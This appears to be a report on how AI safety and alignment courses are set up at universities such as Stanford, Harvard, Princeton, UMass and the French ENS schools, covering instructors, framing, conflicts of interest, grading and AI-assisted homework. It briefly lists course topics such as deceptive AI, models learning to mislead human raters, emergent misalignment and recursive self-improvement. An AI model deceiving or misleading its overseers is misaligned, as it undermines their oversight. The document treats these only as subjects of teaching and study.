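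No official alignment course seems to have followed. In July 2026 the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative described its work as fellowships, reading groups, research projects and general meetings, much as before. The organisers may never have asked for a course. Their published plans for 2025–26 included workshops for university decision-makers and matching senior researchers with grants, but did not mention a course. If they want one, Rosemberg and Klamkin's class is a precedent on their own campus. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student in computer science, could plausibly teach it. He recruits undergraduates from the group for his own projects and calls it "a third lab".

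### Choosing an instructor

The people with the most authority to run a course seldom have the most time for it. The table below gives rough estimates of typical terms at American universities, though individual contracts differ a good deal.

| Possible instructor | Authority | Time available | Likely length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | Can teach, grade and argue for the course in committee | Little, unless the course replaces one they already teach | Decades, though their interests may move on |
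| New assistant professor | Can teach and grade, with less influence over the curriculum | Little, since research largely decides tenure, but more if the course is close to their research | About six years, and much longer with tenure |
| Postdoc (a researcher on a temporary post after a doctorate) | Depends on the appointment, and usually needs a professor's backing | Often a fair amount, if the supervisor agrees | One to three years |
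| Doctoral student | Needs a special appointment or a member of staff to grade | Limited by the thesis and other teaching duties | Two to five years |
| Lecturer in another department | Can teach and grade there, but can't give the course a computer science number | Often a heavy teaching load, which the new course can count towards | From one year to permanent |

A faculty member who researches alignment has a good reason to keep teaching the course, because it trains students who might join their lab. A full professor who agrees out of goodwill may teach it once and then go back to their usual course, although it makes sense for student organisers to look for the most senior supporter they can find when they need approval. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Scott Niekum taught a three-credit graduate course in spring 2026 on ways to align the objectives and behaviour of AI agents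 with human values (Niekum, 2026, *CS 690S*). Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S* (2026) lists Niekum as teaching it again that autumn. Two offerings in a year suggest the course is part of Niekum's regular teaching.

Several people can also share the work. *AI Safety* (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping, 2026) lists three instructors for a six-credit master's lecture course at the University of Tübingen in Germany in summer 2026. If one of them left, the other two could probably keep it going. Stanford's spring seminar on AI safety, CS 521, rotates among faculty. Rotation protects a course against one person's departure, but it works only where several faculty members know the subject, and a university like that has less need for students to start a course.

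A lecturer in another department may be easier to find than a computer scientist. Queens College, part of the City University of New York, offered a course on AI risk through its philosophy department in autumn 2023, open to students of any subject. However, computer science students may not be able to count such a course towards their major.

It is unclear what post Galen Pogoncheff held when he taught UC Santa Barbara's alignment course. UCSB lists the course under the computing major of its College of Creative Studies. UCSB's page *Galen Pogoncheff* also lists a course on projects in computer science, but doesn't give his job title. His email address on that page uses a domain that the university has used for students, so he may well be a doctoral student. If so, the college let him teach his own course without listing a professor alongside him, which is more than most doctoral students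 can expect.

### Stanford's CS 120 and its governance course

At Stanford, a postdoc created an official course with support from senior faculty. Max Lamparth, who trained in physics and moved into language model research in early 2022, finished his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich in August 2023 and came to Stanford as a postdoctoral fellow. According to an older Stanford biography, *Max Lamparth*, he created CS 120, Introduction to AI Safety, and professors Clark Barrett, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards advised his research and teaching.

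The three came from different fields. Barrett is a computer scientist and co-directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Luby works in medicine and co-directs the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which studies threats to human survival. Edwards directs the university's programme in science, technology and society (STS).

The course first ran in spring 2024, less than a year after Lamparth's doctorate, with course numbers in both computer science and STS. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative listed it as STS 10, alongside a four-unit course on catastrophic risks that Edwards and Luby taught. Having an adviser in each programme probably helped Lamparth get both numbers. He taught the course again in autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, only as CS 120, according to his later profile, also titled *Max Lamparth*.

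Lamparth did most of the teaching. The autumn 2024 schedule lists him for 13 of 19 sessions and guests for the other six (Stanford, 2024). A year later, the schedule lists him as teaching or co-teaching 12 of 18, with guests again taking six, and he had two course assistants (Stanford, 2025). Barrett is listed as the professor to contact with concerns about whether the class was respectful and inclusive. Barrett's listed role was small, but it let students take a complaint to someone senior to their teacher.

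In winter 2025 Lamparth added a second course, Introduction to AI Governance (STS 14 and CS 134), with Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science who had given a guest lecture in CS 120 the previous autumn. Stanford's course website lists two primary and two secondary instructors. Judging by the order of the biographies, Reuel and Lamparth were the primary ones, and Edwards and Sanmi Koyejo, an assistant professor of computer science, the secondary ones. Reuel and Lamparth, the junior instructors, had time to teach. They gave all ten weekly lectures, plus an optional recorded one, and handled audit requests and questions about academic honesty. Edwards and Koyejo were senior and had lasting posts, and students with concerns about inclusion went to Koyejo.

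The governance course isn't among Lamparth's courses for 2025–26. In autumn 2025, Reuel and Koyejo taught the subject in a larger course with Nate Persily, a law professor, and Rob Reich, a political theorist. The syllabus, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025), lists the course under law, computer science, communication and political science. It names Reuel, who was still a doctoral student, as an instructor alongside the three professors. The larger course may have replaced the smaller one. If so, the subject gained a much stronger position at Stanford, because two senior professors from other fields now helped teach it.

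Lamparth created CS 120 in an earlier job and kept teaching it after he became a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) lists CS 120 among its foundational courses, with Lamparth as instructor. But he taught all three offerings through autumn 2025, so it was still unclear whether the course could survive without him. A group trying the same approach should ask early which of the advisers would find a replacement instructor.

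### How to describe the subject

Organisers can present alignment as a matter of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), as a technical reliability problem, or as part of AI ethics. The choice affects which departments are likely to be interested. Nobody seems to have surveyed faculty about this, so the best evidence is how existing courses describe themselves, though that covers only courses that departments accepted.

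Computer science courses mostly emphasise reliability. CS 120 focuses on "the technical challenges of creating reliable, ethical, and aligned AI systems". It mainly covers current solutions and their limits, but also covers future risks. Niekum justifies the UMass course by citing "both safety and practicality". In *COS 598A* at Princeton, Henderson (2025) examines what risks modern AI systems pose and whether current safeguards are enough. A professor who doubts that AI could threaten humanity can support any of these courses, because systems that don't do what their builders intend are a problem either way.

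A course that discusses catastrophic risk can still become official, though. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, a management science and engineering course, covers whether misalignment might pose a catastrophic risk. It puts "special emphasis on formalizing ideas" and recommends a graduate course in machine learning beforehand. An engineering department may be willing to consider an alarming question if students have to treat it mathematically.

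Another approach is to start with current systems and reason from them towards future ones. In *About This Course*, the instructor of the winter 2024 course conceded that today's language models would differ from future systems in crucial ways but thought they gave students "a handle for reasoning about future systems". Roughly the second half of the course covered practical techniques. This approach would probably suit a student group whose members care about long-term risks and whose likely sponsor works on language models.

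The ethics framing is the easiest to explain to outsiders, but someone at the university may already teach AI ethics. At Georgia Tech, *CS 6603 Syllabus* (Mandala, 2026) describes a three-credit course on AI ethics and society that covers topics such as employers monitoring their staff and algorithms making college admissions decisions. Georgia Tech has also announced that Justin Biddle, an associate professor, developed a course on AI ethics and policy in the School of Public Policy. A student group proposing a third ethics course there would have to explain what it added, so it would be easier to ask Biddle or Mandala to include a week on alignment.

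Philosophy departments are used to arguing from premises that nobody can yet test, so existential risk as a topic is less of an obstacle there. The Queens College course assigned Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence, along with David Chalmers on the singularity and on whether language models could be conscious. The instructor wrote the syllabus for students with no background in AI and perhaps little in philosophy. A reader suggested adding David Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis, and a philosophy department would probably want an opposing view like this. Persily and colleagues include opposing views from the first lecture, which pairs *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress, with *AI as Normal Technology*, an argument that AI will spread more like earlier inventions.

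Student organisers have mixed feelings about how frank to be. At the 2024 workshop they voted 9 to 0.5 (some people split their votes) that advertising should mention catastrophic risks explicitly, but 8 to 3.5 against being as truthful as possible if that meant sounding gloomy about the future. The second result is a little uncomfortable for organisers who want a department's trust. A group can reasonably choose what to emphasise, but a sponsor who agrees to a course on reliability and then finds that most of the readings are about human extinction will feel misled. It is safer to show a possible sponsor the full reading list at the first meeting.

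Even CS 120 handles its connection with existential risk with some care. Its syllabus notes that much recent writing on the subject, especially on longtermism (the view that the far future matters a great deal morally), came from white men in rich countries, and that the course deliberately draws on a wider range of scholars. The note may reflect sincere concern about the literature, and it also answers a criticism a sceptical colleague might raise.

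### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people who know most about alignment work for the companies that build AI. The clearest case among instructors is Barak, who is also a member of the technical staff at OpenAI. He disclosed this on the Harvard course website under a heading about potential conflicts of interest. He wrote that the class would discuss models from several companies, and that students could take concerns to him, the other course staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. He added that he would count it a great success if graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors.

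The disclosure didn't satisfy everyone. In an online discussion of the course, one reader pointed out that OpenAI had written that it wanted to develop systems capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself or builds its successors. The reader thought this was extremely dangerous, and worried that courses close to the company would dismiss such concerns and focus on short-term harms that might embarrass AI companies.

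Another reader replied that a link with OpenAI wasn't a problem in itself, provided the instructor made clear that many reasonable people consider what AI companies do highly irresponsible. This reader was inclined to trust that Barak had handled it reasonably, and was more concerned that people who are very worried about AI rarely get to teach such courses because of how computer science departments select their faculty.

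The published schedule counts against the strongest version of the criticism. Barak gave a whole session to recursive self-improvement and others to deceptive AI and to military and surveillance uses, which are not minor problems. But the schedule doesn't show how critically the class treated these topics. In anonymous feedback, some students wanted more time to question guest speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims, and a few felt that recording the sessions discouraged candid discussion.

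The choice of guests raises a similar issue. Of the ten scheduled guest lecturers, four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic, one at Google DeepMind, and two at the research organisations Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Barak, posting as boazbarak, addressed the number of OpenAI speakers in a reply under *Learnings from AI safety course so far*. He wanted each lecture to fit with what students had already seen, and to avoid a series of outside speakers giving "canned talks". That's a fair teaching reason, and colleagues are easier to brief than strangers, but it still leaves students hearing mostly from people with a stake in the industry.

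The industry connection attracted some students. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, an organiser of Harvard's student group gave Barak's industry expertise as a reason for taking the class. A department that ruled out everyone with a company post would lose some of the most knowledgeable teachers available, and many universities might have nobody left to ask.

Conflicts of interest can also arise when an instructor has no second job. CS 120 had guests from OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2025, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety offers companies membership at $50,000 to $300,000 a year. Members at the top level can work with faculty to define research projects. There is no sign that members influence the teaching, and Lamparth is openly critical of the industry. In a 2026 interview with Obeid, a programme manager at Hoover, he warned that the leading companies "risk dictating what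 research topics are viable" if they keep restricting academic access to their models. Student groups also have funders with their own views, so a department would be justified in asking the groups for the same openness.

The Harvard note is a sensible minimum for a course taught by a company employee, and its most useful part is the option to complain to the school's administration instead of to Barak. With little extra work, a department could also have a colleague without company ties review the reading list or grade work that criticises the instructor's employer. Students can help by suggesting independent speakers and critics while the instructor is still planning the schedule.

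## Turning a discussion programme into a graded course

A student fellowship needs little more than a reading list and a good facilitator, but a graded course also needs someone who can explain why one student got an A and another a B. Most of the changes made when a fellowship becomes a course follow from this requirement.

### What grading adds

Learning aims are the easiest part, because good fellowships already have them. According to MAIA's *Week 6*, participants should be able to give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI. An instructor could use that unchanged as an exam question. But an instructor could not sensibly grade an aim listed in MAIA's *Week 1*, understanding the format of the programme.

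Prerequisites matter more once a student can fail. A fellowship can offer newcomers optional videos, but a course has to warn students who are likely to struggle. For CS 2881r at Harvard, Barak required proofs, probability, information theory, the basics of machine learning and enough Python to train a simple neural network. Niekum sets no formal prerequisites at UMass but strongly recommends graduate-level machine learning.

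Student organisers rarely need rules on lateness, cheating or disability, but a graded course does. Niekum's syllabus is a good model for all three. Most late work loses two points a day for up to a week, and students can skip three reading critiques without penalty. The syllabus includes the university's statement on academic integrity and asks students with a registered disability to request arrangements within two weeks. For CS 120, Stanford gives every student six late days and promises not to change readings with less than 14 days' notice. Small errors in a syllabus can leave grades undefined. The published CS 120 scale, for example, gives a B for 80 to 82 percent and a B− for 76 to 78, but no grade for 79.

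### Harvard's CS 2881r

Barak and his staff have published an unusual amount about how CS 2881r worked in autumn 2025, its first year. They capped enrolment to keep discussion manageable and limit computing costs.

Homework Zero, the entry test, was due on 4 August, a month before the first lecture. Applicants replicated a variant of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. According to the *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, they received code, instructions and up to $40 for computing. The staff chose students by their homework score, interest and background, and 65 enrolled. The acceptance rate is unknown because nobody has published how many people submitted the homework, though 274 filled in the interest form.

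The class met once a week for two hours and 45 minutes. Students commented on the readings beforehand through an online tool called Perusall, though the staff enforced this only lightly. In most weeks a group of about four also presented a small experiment related to the lecture. The presentations took a lot of work but earned no credit.

The graded work consisted mainly of two projects. For the midterm, students replicated one of five suggested papers with a small change, such as testing the result on a different model. For the final project, most students worked in groups of two to four and could either extend a replication or attempt open-ended research. Every group produced a poster and a five- to ten-page paper in the style of a machine learning conference. Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) includes a project by Chooi, Wang and two others on subliminal learning, in which one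 model acquires another's hidden traits from data that looks unrelated, such as a preference for owls from lists of numbers.

The course reimbursed each group up to about $50 for the midterm project and $500 for the final one. With 65 students in groups of two to four, the total could have reached roughly $9,000 to $18,000, but most groups spent much less. A department without that money could still run the midterm project.

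The staff liked replications because they are hard to do but easy to check, since a grader can compare the student's figure with the one in the paper. Supervising projects took much more time. About two weeks into the final project, each group had to meet a teaching fellow and write a one-page proposal. Most groups went to the head teaching fellow, who knew the subject best and had to limit meetings to 30 minutes. With three students per group, one round of meetings would take about 11 hours. They also collected a long list of project ideas from other researchers, but only about five projects came from it.

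The head teaching fellow would keep the general structure but start the final projects earlier, since students had only about a month for them. Other suggested changes were to publish the marking criteria with each assignment, enforce the reading a little more strictly and give credit for the weekly presentations. The head teaching fellow also doubted that the course would have gone as well if it had been an undergraduate course, because the staff relied on students to interpret vague instructions in good faith. Undergraduates did take it, and when Barak (2026) taught it again the following autumn, the students writing up the lectures included sophomores. Selected undergraduates can evidently cope with vague instructions, but a course open to everyone would need clearer ones.

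### The official evaluation

Harvard (2025) reports responses from 44 of the 65 enrolled students. The 35 who gave an overall rating scored the course 4.43 out of 5 on average, compared with a department mean of 3.99. Students also rated the assignments above the department's average, at 4.19 compared with 3.79.

Feedback on student work was the weak point, scoring 3.59, slightly below the department's 3.68. Nine of the 32 students who answered rated it fair or unsatisfactory. One group didn't know how closely its replication needed to match the original. Other students complained that requirements changed with less than a week's notice and that they had to follow the course across Slack, Perusall, Google Forms and a personal website.

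The workload was fairly light, averaging about five and a half hours a week outside class. Ten of 32 students found the course easy or very easy, and several asked for more assignments. Early in the term, Barak, posting as boazbarak, had written that weekly homework was hard to set for such a broad course and that he feared students learned less when the lectures became too philosophical.

The overall score is weaker evidence for the course design than it looks. Every student had applied for a place and, for the entry test, spent part of the summer on a replication for no credit. Students that interested in alignment would probably rate any competent course on it highly. The staff had also screened out many of the applicants most likely to struggle with the projects. Fourteen students said the course met a degree requirement, but they still had to compete for a place. The department's mean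 presumably includes many courses that don't select their students.

Thirty students gave no overall rating. If they had averaged about 3.5, the class as a whole would only have matched the department's rating. The department's figure has missing answers too, so they are a smaller problem than the selection of students. The gap between the two ratings is about three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A comparison with other seminars that select their students would be fairer, though it would still measure satisfaction rather than learning. Because this course selected its students, a department planning an open course should not expect a rating of 4.43.

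### Quizzes at Stanford and debates at Princeton

CS 120 spreads assessment over the whole term. In autumn 2025, students had a week to complete each take-home quiz on the lectures and required readings. A final project counted for a third of the grade and two peer reviews together for a twelfth, which left seven-twelfths for the quizzes and any other work. The project could be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations. One quiz helped students find a project topic, and later quizzes were shorter to leave time for the project.

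In COS 598A, Henderson's spring 2025 seminar at Princeton, debates about papers counted for 35 percent of the grade, participation for 15 percent and a project for 50 percent. A full panel had five students. One presented the paper in at most eight minutes, two criticised it as a conference reviewer would, and two defended it. The critics had to be precise. If they called the experiments unconvincing, they had to say which ones were missing. The audience scored the paper before and after the debate, and the staff shared both sets of scores with the class.

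Each student took part in two debates and wrote at least four responses to readings, which staff graded for effort and depth, not correctness. With two panels a week for about ten weeks, the format had room for about 50 students.

Other courses use parts of the same approach. Northeastern's *Actionable Interpretability* gives 40 percent of the grade for assigned roles in discussion, with a published marking scheme. Stanford's course on constrained and safe AI gives 30 percent for leading a discussion of a paper and 60 percent for a research project (*Course Requirements*, 2026). Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a shared graduate course, grades only the final project. That is simple to run, but students may not find out until the end that they have misunderstood something.

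Stanford's format seems the best for undergraduates, because students who are lost find out the same week and those who can't run experiments can still do a good project. Princeton's suits a small staff better, because much of the grading happens during class. Written work takes far longer to grade. Niekum asks for a critique of each reading, usually two per class. For 30 students, that could mean about 1,300 critiques a term, or 43 hours of marking at two minutes each.

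Quizzes are the easiest to defend to a committee because they have right answers and another instructor could apply the same standard. Debate grades can seem to reward confidence unless the instructor publishes criteria, as Northeastern does. Harvard's original course page would be the hardest to defend, because it said the staff would determine the assignments and other requirements later. A committee might accept that from a well-known professor, but probably not from a postdoc proposing a first course.

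### When AI can do the homework

Students take Stanford's quizzes at home, which is a problem because they can use AI to answer them. Kästner (2026) reports in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* that in about 2021 he tried GPT-3, an early language model, on the reading quizzes for his software course at Carnegie Mellon. It gave convincing answers without seeing the assigned paper. Five years later, AI agents could do all his assignments.

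Replication homework has the same problem. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a typical replication exercise is about that size. Homework Zero came with code and instructions, so much of the remaining work was running experiments and fixing errors, which agents do well. An agent can also check its output against the known result. So a grader can't tell from a correct figure whether the student understands it.

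Barak encouraged students to use AI in 2025 and made the assignments more ambitious to compensate. The head teaching fellow thought the required twist made students do more than run a coding agent on existing code, but accepted that AI might eventually make this too easy as well.

Agents still fail at harder replications. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 recent machine learning papers. The best success rate was 41 percent when papers came with code, data and trained models, 27 percent when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15 percent when it also had to write the code. These figures are a poor guide to how much replication work students could hand to an agent. Three of the four models were open-weight, and none was among the strongest available. The agents also worked alone, whereas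 a student can tell an agent to keep going. *RECLAIM* describes the simpler task of rerunning released code as effectively saturated.

The most common mistake in that experiment was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A course could grade that checking, for instance by asking students to record what they verified and why.

Two other experiments suggest that finished code is now weak evidence of learning. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used coding agents did better on an initial programming task than people who used chatbots, but understood their code much less well. Novices with agents submitted code as accurate as that of experts. The agents didn't improve accuracy when participants had to extend the code, which gives some support to Harvard's twist. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs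 of students building software with agents. The students were supposed to stay in control by writing specifications, but the agents wrote 69 percent of those too. The paper advises teachers to assess what students specify and review, and what they can explain.

Several courses in 2026 also allowed AI for most work and tested students' own understanding separately. Niekum allowed it for everything except short in-class quizzes, worth 20 percent of the grade, and said he set the quizzes because he allowed AI elsewhere. They cover basic points from the readings and homework, and students who did the work without relying too heavily on AI shouldn't need to study for them. MIT's *Course policy on the use of GAI in homework and project*, for a course on robotic manipulation, allows any tool for any purpose except on communication assignments. Students show their own understanding in class and in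 exams.

Kästner replaced written reflections with conversations. After each assignment, every student meets a teaching assistant for 15 minutes and answers questions about the work. The meeting is pass or fail and counts for 20 percent of the assignment's points. Quite a few students fail the first time, but they can try again without penalty, which makes it less important that some assistants are stricter than others. Kästner admits that the format is harder on students with anxiety, but points out that written exams are too, and that formal disability arrangements can help with both.

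The main drawback of oral exams is the time they take. Linn (2026), in *What I Learned from Giving 71 Oral Exams in 12 Days*, averaged about six a day, a pace few instructors could keep up alongside their other work.

Some teachers have tried simpler solutions. *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the mathematician Richard Borcherds now gives credit for homework handed in on time, whether or not it is correct. He calls this "not a very good system" but has found nothing better. It would work well enough for reading responses, which Princeton already graded mainly for effort. In 2025–26, Stanford let law students in its AI governance course use AI for their research papers if they disclosed how, but warned that any hallucination would mean a failing grade. This encourages students to check citations carefully, but it doesn't show whether they could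 defend their arguments.

In-class quizzes and short conversations look like the best options for an alignment course, though there is little evidence yet on whether they improve learning. Kästner says another Stanford course, CS 221, is apparently testing the conversations in a controlled experiment this autumn.

### From eight discussions to a 14-week course

MAIA's summer 2026 programme is a convenient starting point. It has eight discussions and adds a self-paced introduction to machine learning. The plan below turns it into a two-unit course at Berkeley, with 14 meetings and a project. It assumes 30 students who can program and have some background in machine learning.

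| Week | Topic from the fellowship | What the course adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to machine learning | A taught session, an ungraded check of prerequisites and the full grading rules |
| 2 | Trends and timelines | Quiz 1 and a written prediction that students revisit at the end |
| 3 | Outer alignment | Quiz 2 and the first paper debate |
| 4 | None | A practical session on running a small experiment, after which students start a replication in pairs |
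| 5 | Inner alignment | Quiz 3 and a debate |
| 6 | Threat models | Quiz 4 and a debate |
| 7 | None | Replications due, individual conversations and a class on what failed |
| 8 | Control and scalable oversight | Quiz 5 and project proposals |
| 9 | Interpretability | Quiz 6 and a debate |
| 10 | Evaluations, which the fellowship combines with interpretability | Quiz 7 and a debate |
| 11 | Governance and liability | Quiz 8 and the last debate |
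| 12 | None, as the careers session moves outside class | A project workshop with the staff |
| 13 | None | Presentations by five groups |
| 14 | None | Presentations by the other five groups, with papers due |

Most of the fellowship's reading can stay in the graded course. MAIA's Week 2, for example, assigns a paper by Wen and colleagues on how models can learn to mislead the people who rate their answers. Henderson offered the same paper for debate at Princeton, so it would work for the first panel. The student group can run the careers session itself.

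Each student debates once, in one of six panels of five. Students do projects in groups of three, and proposals are due in week 8, which leaves them more time than students had at Harvard. The marking times below are estimates, but the 15-minute conversations follow Kästner's format.

| Assessed work | Share of grade | What the staff mark | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight in-class quizzes | 20% | 240 quizzes at 2 minutes | 8 |
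| Replication | 15% | 15 reports at 30 minutes | 7.5 |
| Conversation about the replication | 10% | 30 conversations at 15 minutes, plus 10 repeats | 10 |
| Paper debate | 15% | Comments for 30 students at 5 minutes | 2.5 |
| Project proposal | 5% | 10 proposals at 30 minutes, including a meeting | 5 |
| Project paper and presentation | 25% | 10 papers at 1 hour | 10 |
| Conversation about the project | 10% | 30 conversations at 15 minutes | 7.5 |
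| Total | 100% | | 50.5 |

The total averages about three and a half hours a week, but the work is uneven. The replications take 17.5 hours around week 7, and the final projects take another 17.5 hours at the end of term. An instructor with one teaching assistant could manage this, but one working alone might drop the second round of conversations and question each student during the presentations instead, which would save 7.5 hours. These figures don't include preparing classes or writing the quizzes.

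Students who used to run the fellowship could lead small discussion groups and try out the replication beforehand to see how much of it an agent can do unaided. They shouldn't grade their classmates, so the department still has to find those 50 hours of staff time.

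## The Turing Seminar: volunteers teaching accredited courses in France

A department that can't spare 50 hours of staff time can sometimes get those hours from people outside it. The French nonprofit EffiSciences began teaching an AI safety course for credit, the Turing Seminar, in 2022, the nonprofit's first year. The course runs at two separate institutions called École normale supérieure (ENS), one on the rue d'Ulm in central Paris and the other at Paris-Saclay, south of the city. Both are small, highly selective state schools that train many of France's researchers.

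Most of the evidence about the seminar comes from the people who taught it. In a 2023 review of their first year, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet wrote that EffiSciences started in January 2022 and had grown to about 20 volunteers and four employees, who also worked on biological risks and climate change. They noted that AI ethics already had academic approval in France, so professors could easily teach it and get support for researching it. They thought the most scientifically grounded work in AI safety could win the same approval.

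### Who the teachers were

The main teacher, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (also spelled Ségerie), was a recent graduate. *CV Segerie 2026* lists 2020–21 as his year on the MVA, a research master's in mathematics, computer vision and machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay. He spent the next year as chief technology officer of a startup, then began teaching on the MVA in 2022.

Some of the others were probably students. Dana co-founded EffiSciences, helped teach the seminar and is now a doctoral student at Inria, the French national institute for computing research. He doesn't give his status in 2022, but he was most likely still studying. The status of Siméon Campos, another co-founder, is also unclear for that time.

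Segerie, a recent graduate, led the seminar with help from volunteers, so it isn't a student-taught course in the Berkeley sense. This has some advantages over using current students. Segerie had taken the degree himself, so he knew roughly what his students had already covered, and he had no exams to sit.

### How the seminar got in

Nobody seems to have published which professor agreed to the seminar or whom the organisers approached. The organisers' only advice to other groups is that, if they have someone who can teach, "sending a couple of emails" to ask about a course could be worth a try. They don't say how many of their own emails went unanswered, so getting a course approved may be harder than this suggests.

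The decision on the MVA probably lay with the mathematics department of ENS Paris-Saclay, which runs the degree. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *M2 Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage*, the school shares the programme with Université Paris Cité, and the Institut Polytechnique de Paris co-accredits it. The organisers appear to use "accredited" to mean that their course counts towards a degree like this one. The school could already award credit, so EffiSciences didn't need that power itself.

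French institutions commonly hire outside professionals, called *vacataires*, on contracts to teach by the hour. ENS may have hired Segerie this way, though neither has said so. If it did, the seminar would meet the definition of an official course even though an outside body designed it. The department would have taken on the course without assigning permanent staff to teach it.

Personal connections may have helped too. Segerie assessed student groups' technical AI safety projects for another MVA course, Responsible Machine Learning, although he doesn't say when. EffiSciences worked with other researchers on an AI safety exam for the researchers' own course, and a two-month hackathon at the Collège de France also counted as an assignment for an AI course. Like the research mentoring at Georgia Tech, these smaller jobs let professors judge the work before agreeing to a whole course.

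The organisers also ran a larger hackathon in October 2022, with about 150 students. They later thought the two hackathons had taken too much time and money (about €12,000), but credited them with making EffiSciences known to French institutions. If the seminar began that autumn, the publicity came too late to get it approved, though it may have helped it continue.

### The first year

The seminar had ten two-hour sessions. Segerie adapted the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, which many student reading groups also used, added material on interpretability, and wrote about 1,000 slides. The course started with what the best AI systems could do, went on to how they might become dangerous, and ended with the interpretability of image models and transformers (the type of neural network behind language models). The organisers found it important to keep an academic course interactive, so they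 included ten-minute discussions in some sessions and exercises after each part of a lesson.

The three courses had forty students in total and were probably taught at two institutions. The organisers write in their summary that the courses were at "France's top 3 universities", but elsewhere they name the MVA, ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm, and the MVA belongs to ENS Paris-Saclay.

By the time of the review, five of the 40 were looking for further training, and two were due to teach the course the following year. The organisers concluded that the seminar "hasn't been a very efficient way of engaging people". Their ten-day residential bootcamp, ML4Good, looked much more effective, since 16 of its 36 participants had become highly involved in the field.

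That comparison is a bit unfair to the seminar. People who attend a ten-day bootcamp are already keen, whereas a master's student may choose a short elective because it fits the timetable. The two measures also differ, since looking for training is not the same as being highly involved. Five in 40 isn't obviously worse than the share of engaged members that Georgia Tech's organisers estimated for their fellowship.

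The organisers partly blamed a lack of internships. Many of the best students wanted one in France and couldn't find any relevant to AI safety. The MVA requires every student to do a research internship worth 20 credits, lasting at least four months and starting from mid-April. So a student who became interested in alignment during the autumn had only a few months to find a placement, and without one would spend the rest of the degree working on something else. EffiSciences responded by planning its own internships and had taken on one research intern by the time of the review. The problem would be smaller for an American student group whose members have free summers.

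The organisers still thought the seminar was worthwhile because it strengthened their credibility and their relationship with the universities. They also believed it proved that subjects such as interpretability were mature enough to teach. No professor has publicly confirmed that the seminar improved the organisers' standing with the universities, but the schools' later behaviour supports this. The schools kept the course, and by late 2024 ENS Paris-Saclay was working with the same team on a free online course.

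### From EffiSciences to CeSIA

The seminar's second year ended with a weekend hackathon in November 2023. EffiSciences' *Results from the Turing Seminar hackathon* reports 28 projects by 44 participants, about as many people as enrolled the previous year. Most projects summarised existing research or policy debates, and a few were experiments. David Heurtel-Depeiges adapted a method for splitting a language model's internal activity into separate features so that it worked on an image model. He judged 46 of 100 random features to have a single, understandable meaning, compared with two of 100 random neurons.

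In March 2024 Segerie co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), and the seminar moved there with him. In its launch announcement, CeSIA reported eight employees, three freelancers and numerous volunteers. Its funders included Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Segerie, the main teacher, now had a full-time job in AI safety that didn't depend on the university, which put him in a stronger position than most postdocs or doctoral students who start a course.

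CeSIA also tries to influence policy, which raises a conflict of interest much like Barak's at Harvard. It advises the French government, and Segerie started an international campaign for "red lines" that AI developers must not cross. A department might reasonably ask whether students can disagree with a teacher who campaigns on the subject. The 2023 projects are mildly reassuring. Two students wrote a rebuttal of Segerie's sceptical essay on interpretability, and he replied in comments on their document. Two others set out the arguments for and against releasing powerful models openly. CeSIA has since warned about the risks of doing so. But EffiSciences chose which projects to publicise, so these may not be typical.

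The course has shrunk from 20 hours to 14. AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses* describes a later edition at the two schools as seven two-hour sessions and a project. That edition probably ran in autumn 2024, judging by its place in the list. The organisers haven't explained the change, but they may have learned from the one-day version of the seminar, which they ran three times in their first year for 45 students and considered an efficient way to teach the basics.

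The seminar was still on the MVA's official course list for 2026–27, as a first-semester course in French with 12 hours of lectures and continuous assessment. It carries 2.5 of the 60 European credits in a full-time year, while most other courses on the list carry five. Université Paris-Saclay's *M2 Mathematics, Vision, Learning* lists 180 places on the MVA and a start date of 21 September, so the seminar should have run this autumn.

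The official title translates as "Turing Seminar: safety and interpretability of general-purpose AI". On his website, Segerie calls it an introduction to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The official title is more cautious and gives equal space to interpretability, the part of the course a mathematics department would most easily recognise as its own subject.

The official list doesn't name a teacher. Segerie says he has been head teacher at both schools since 2022, and there is no reason to doubt it. Nobody has published a list of the other teachers in 2025 or 2026, or said whether the two students from the first year went on to teach as planned. *Education & Projects*, the web page of an ENS student in Paris, provides a little independent evidence that at least one student saw the course as the outside organisation's. It names the professor for most of the courses the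 student took, but lists the AI safety course as "AI Safety Atlas (CesIA)".

### The AI Safety Atlas

The AI Safety Atlas is a free textbook that CeSIA developed from the seminar. Its funding page on Manifund, a site where donors support individual projects, describes the book as a way to combine the usual scattered blog posts and papers into one continuous account, including an adaptation of the seminar. CeSIA says most of the money came through Ryan Kidd, who chose to pass a Manifund grant on to the project.

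A textbook makes a course easier for a new instructor to teach, because they don't have to reconstruct the argument from their predecessor's slides. It may also reassure a curriculum committee, which would probably prefer it to a list of blog posts.

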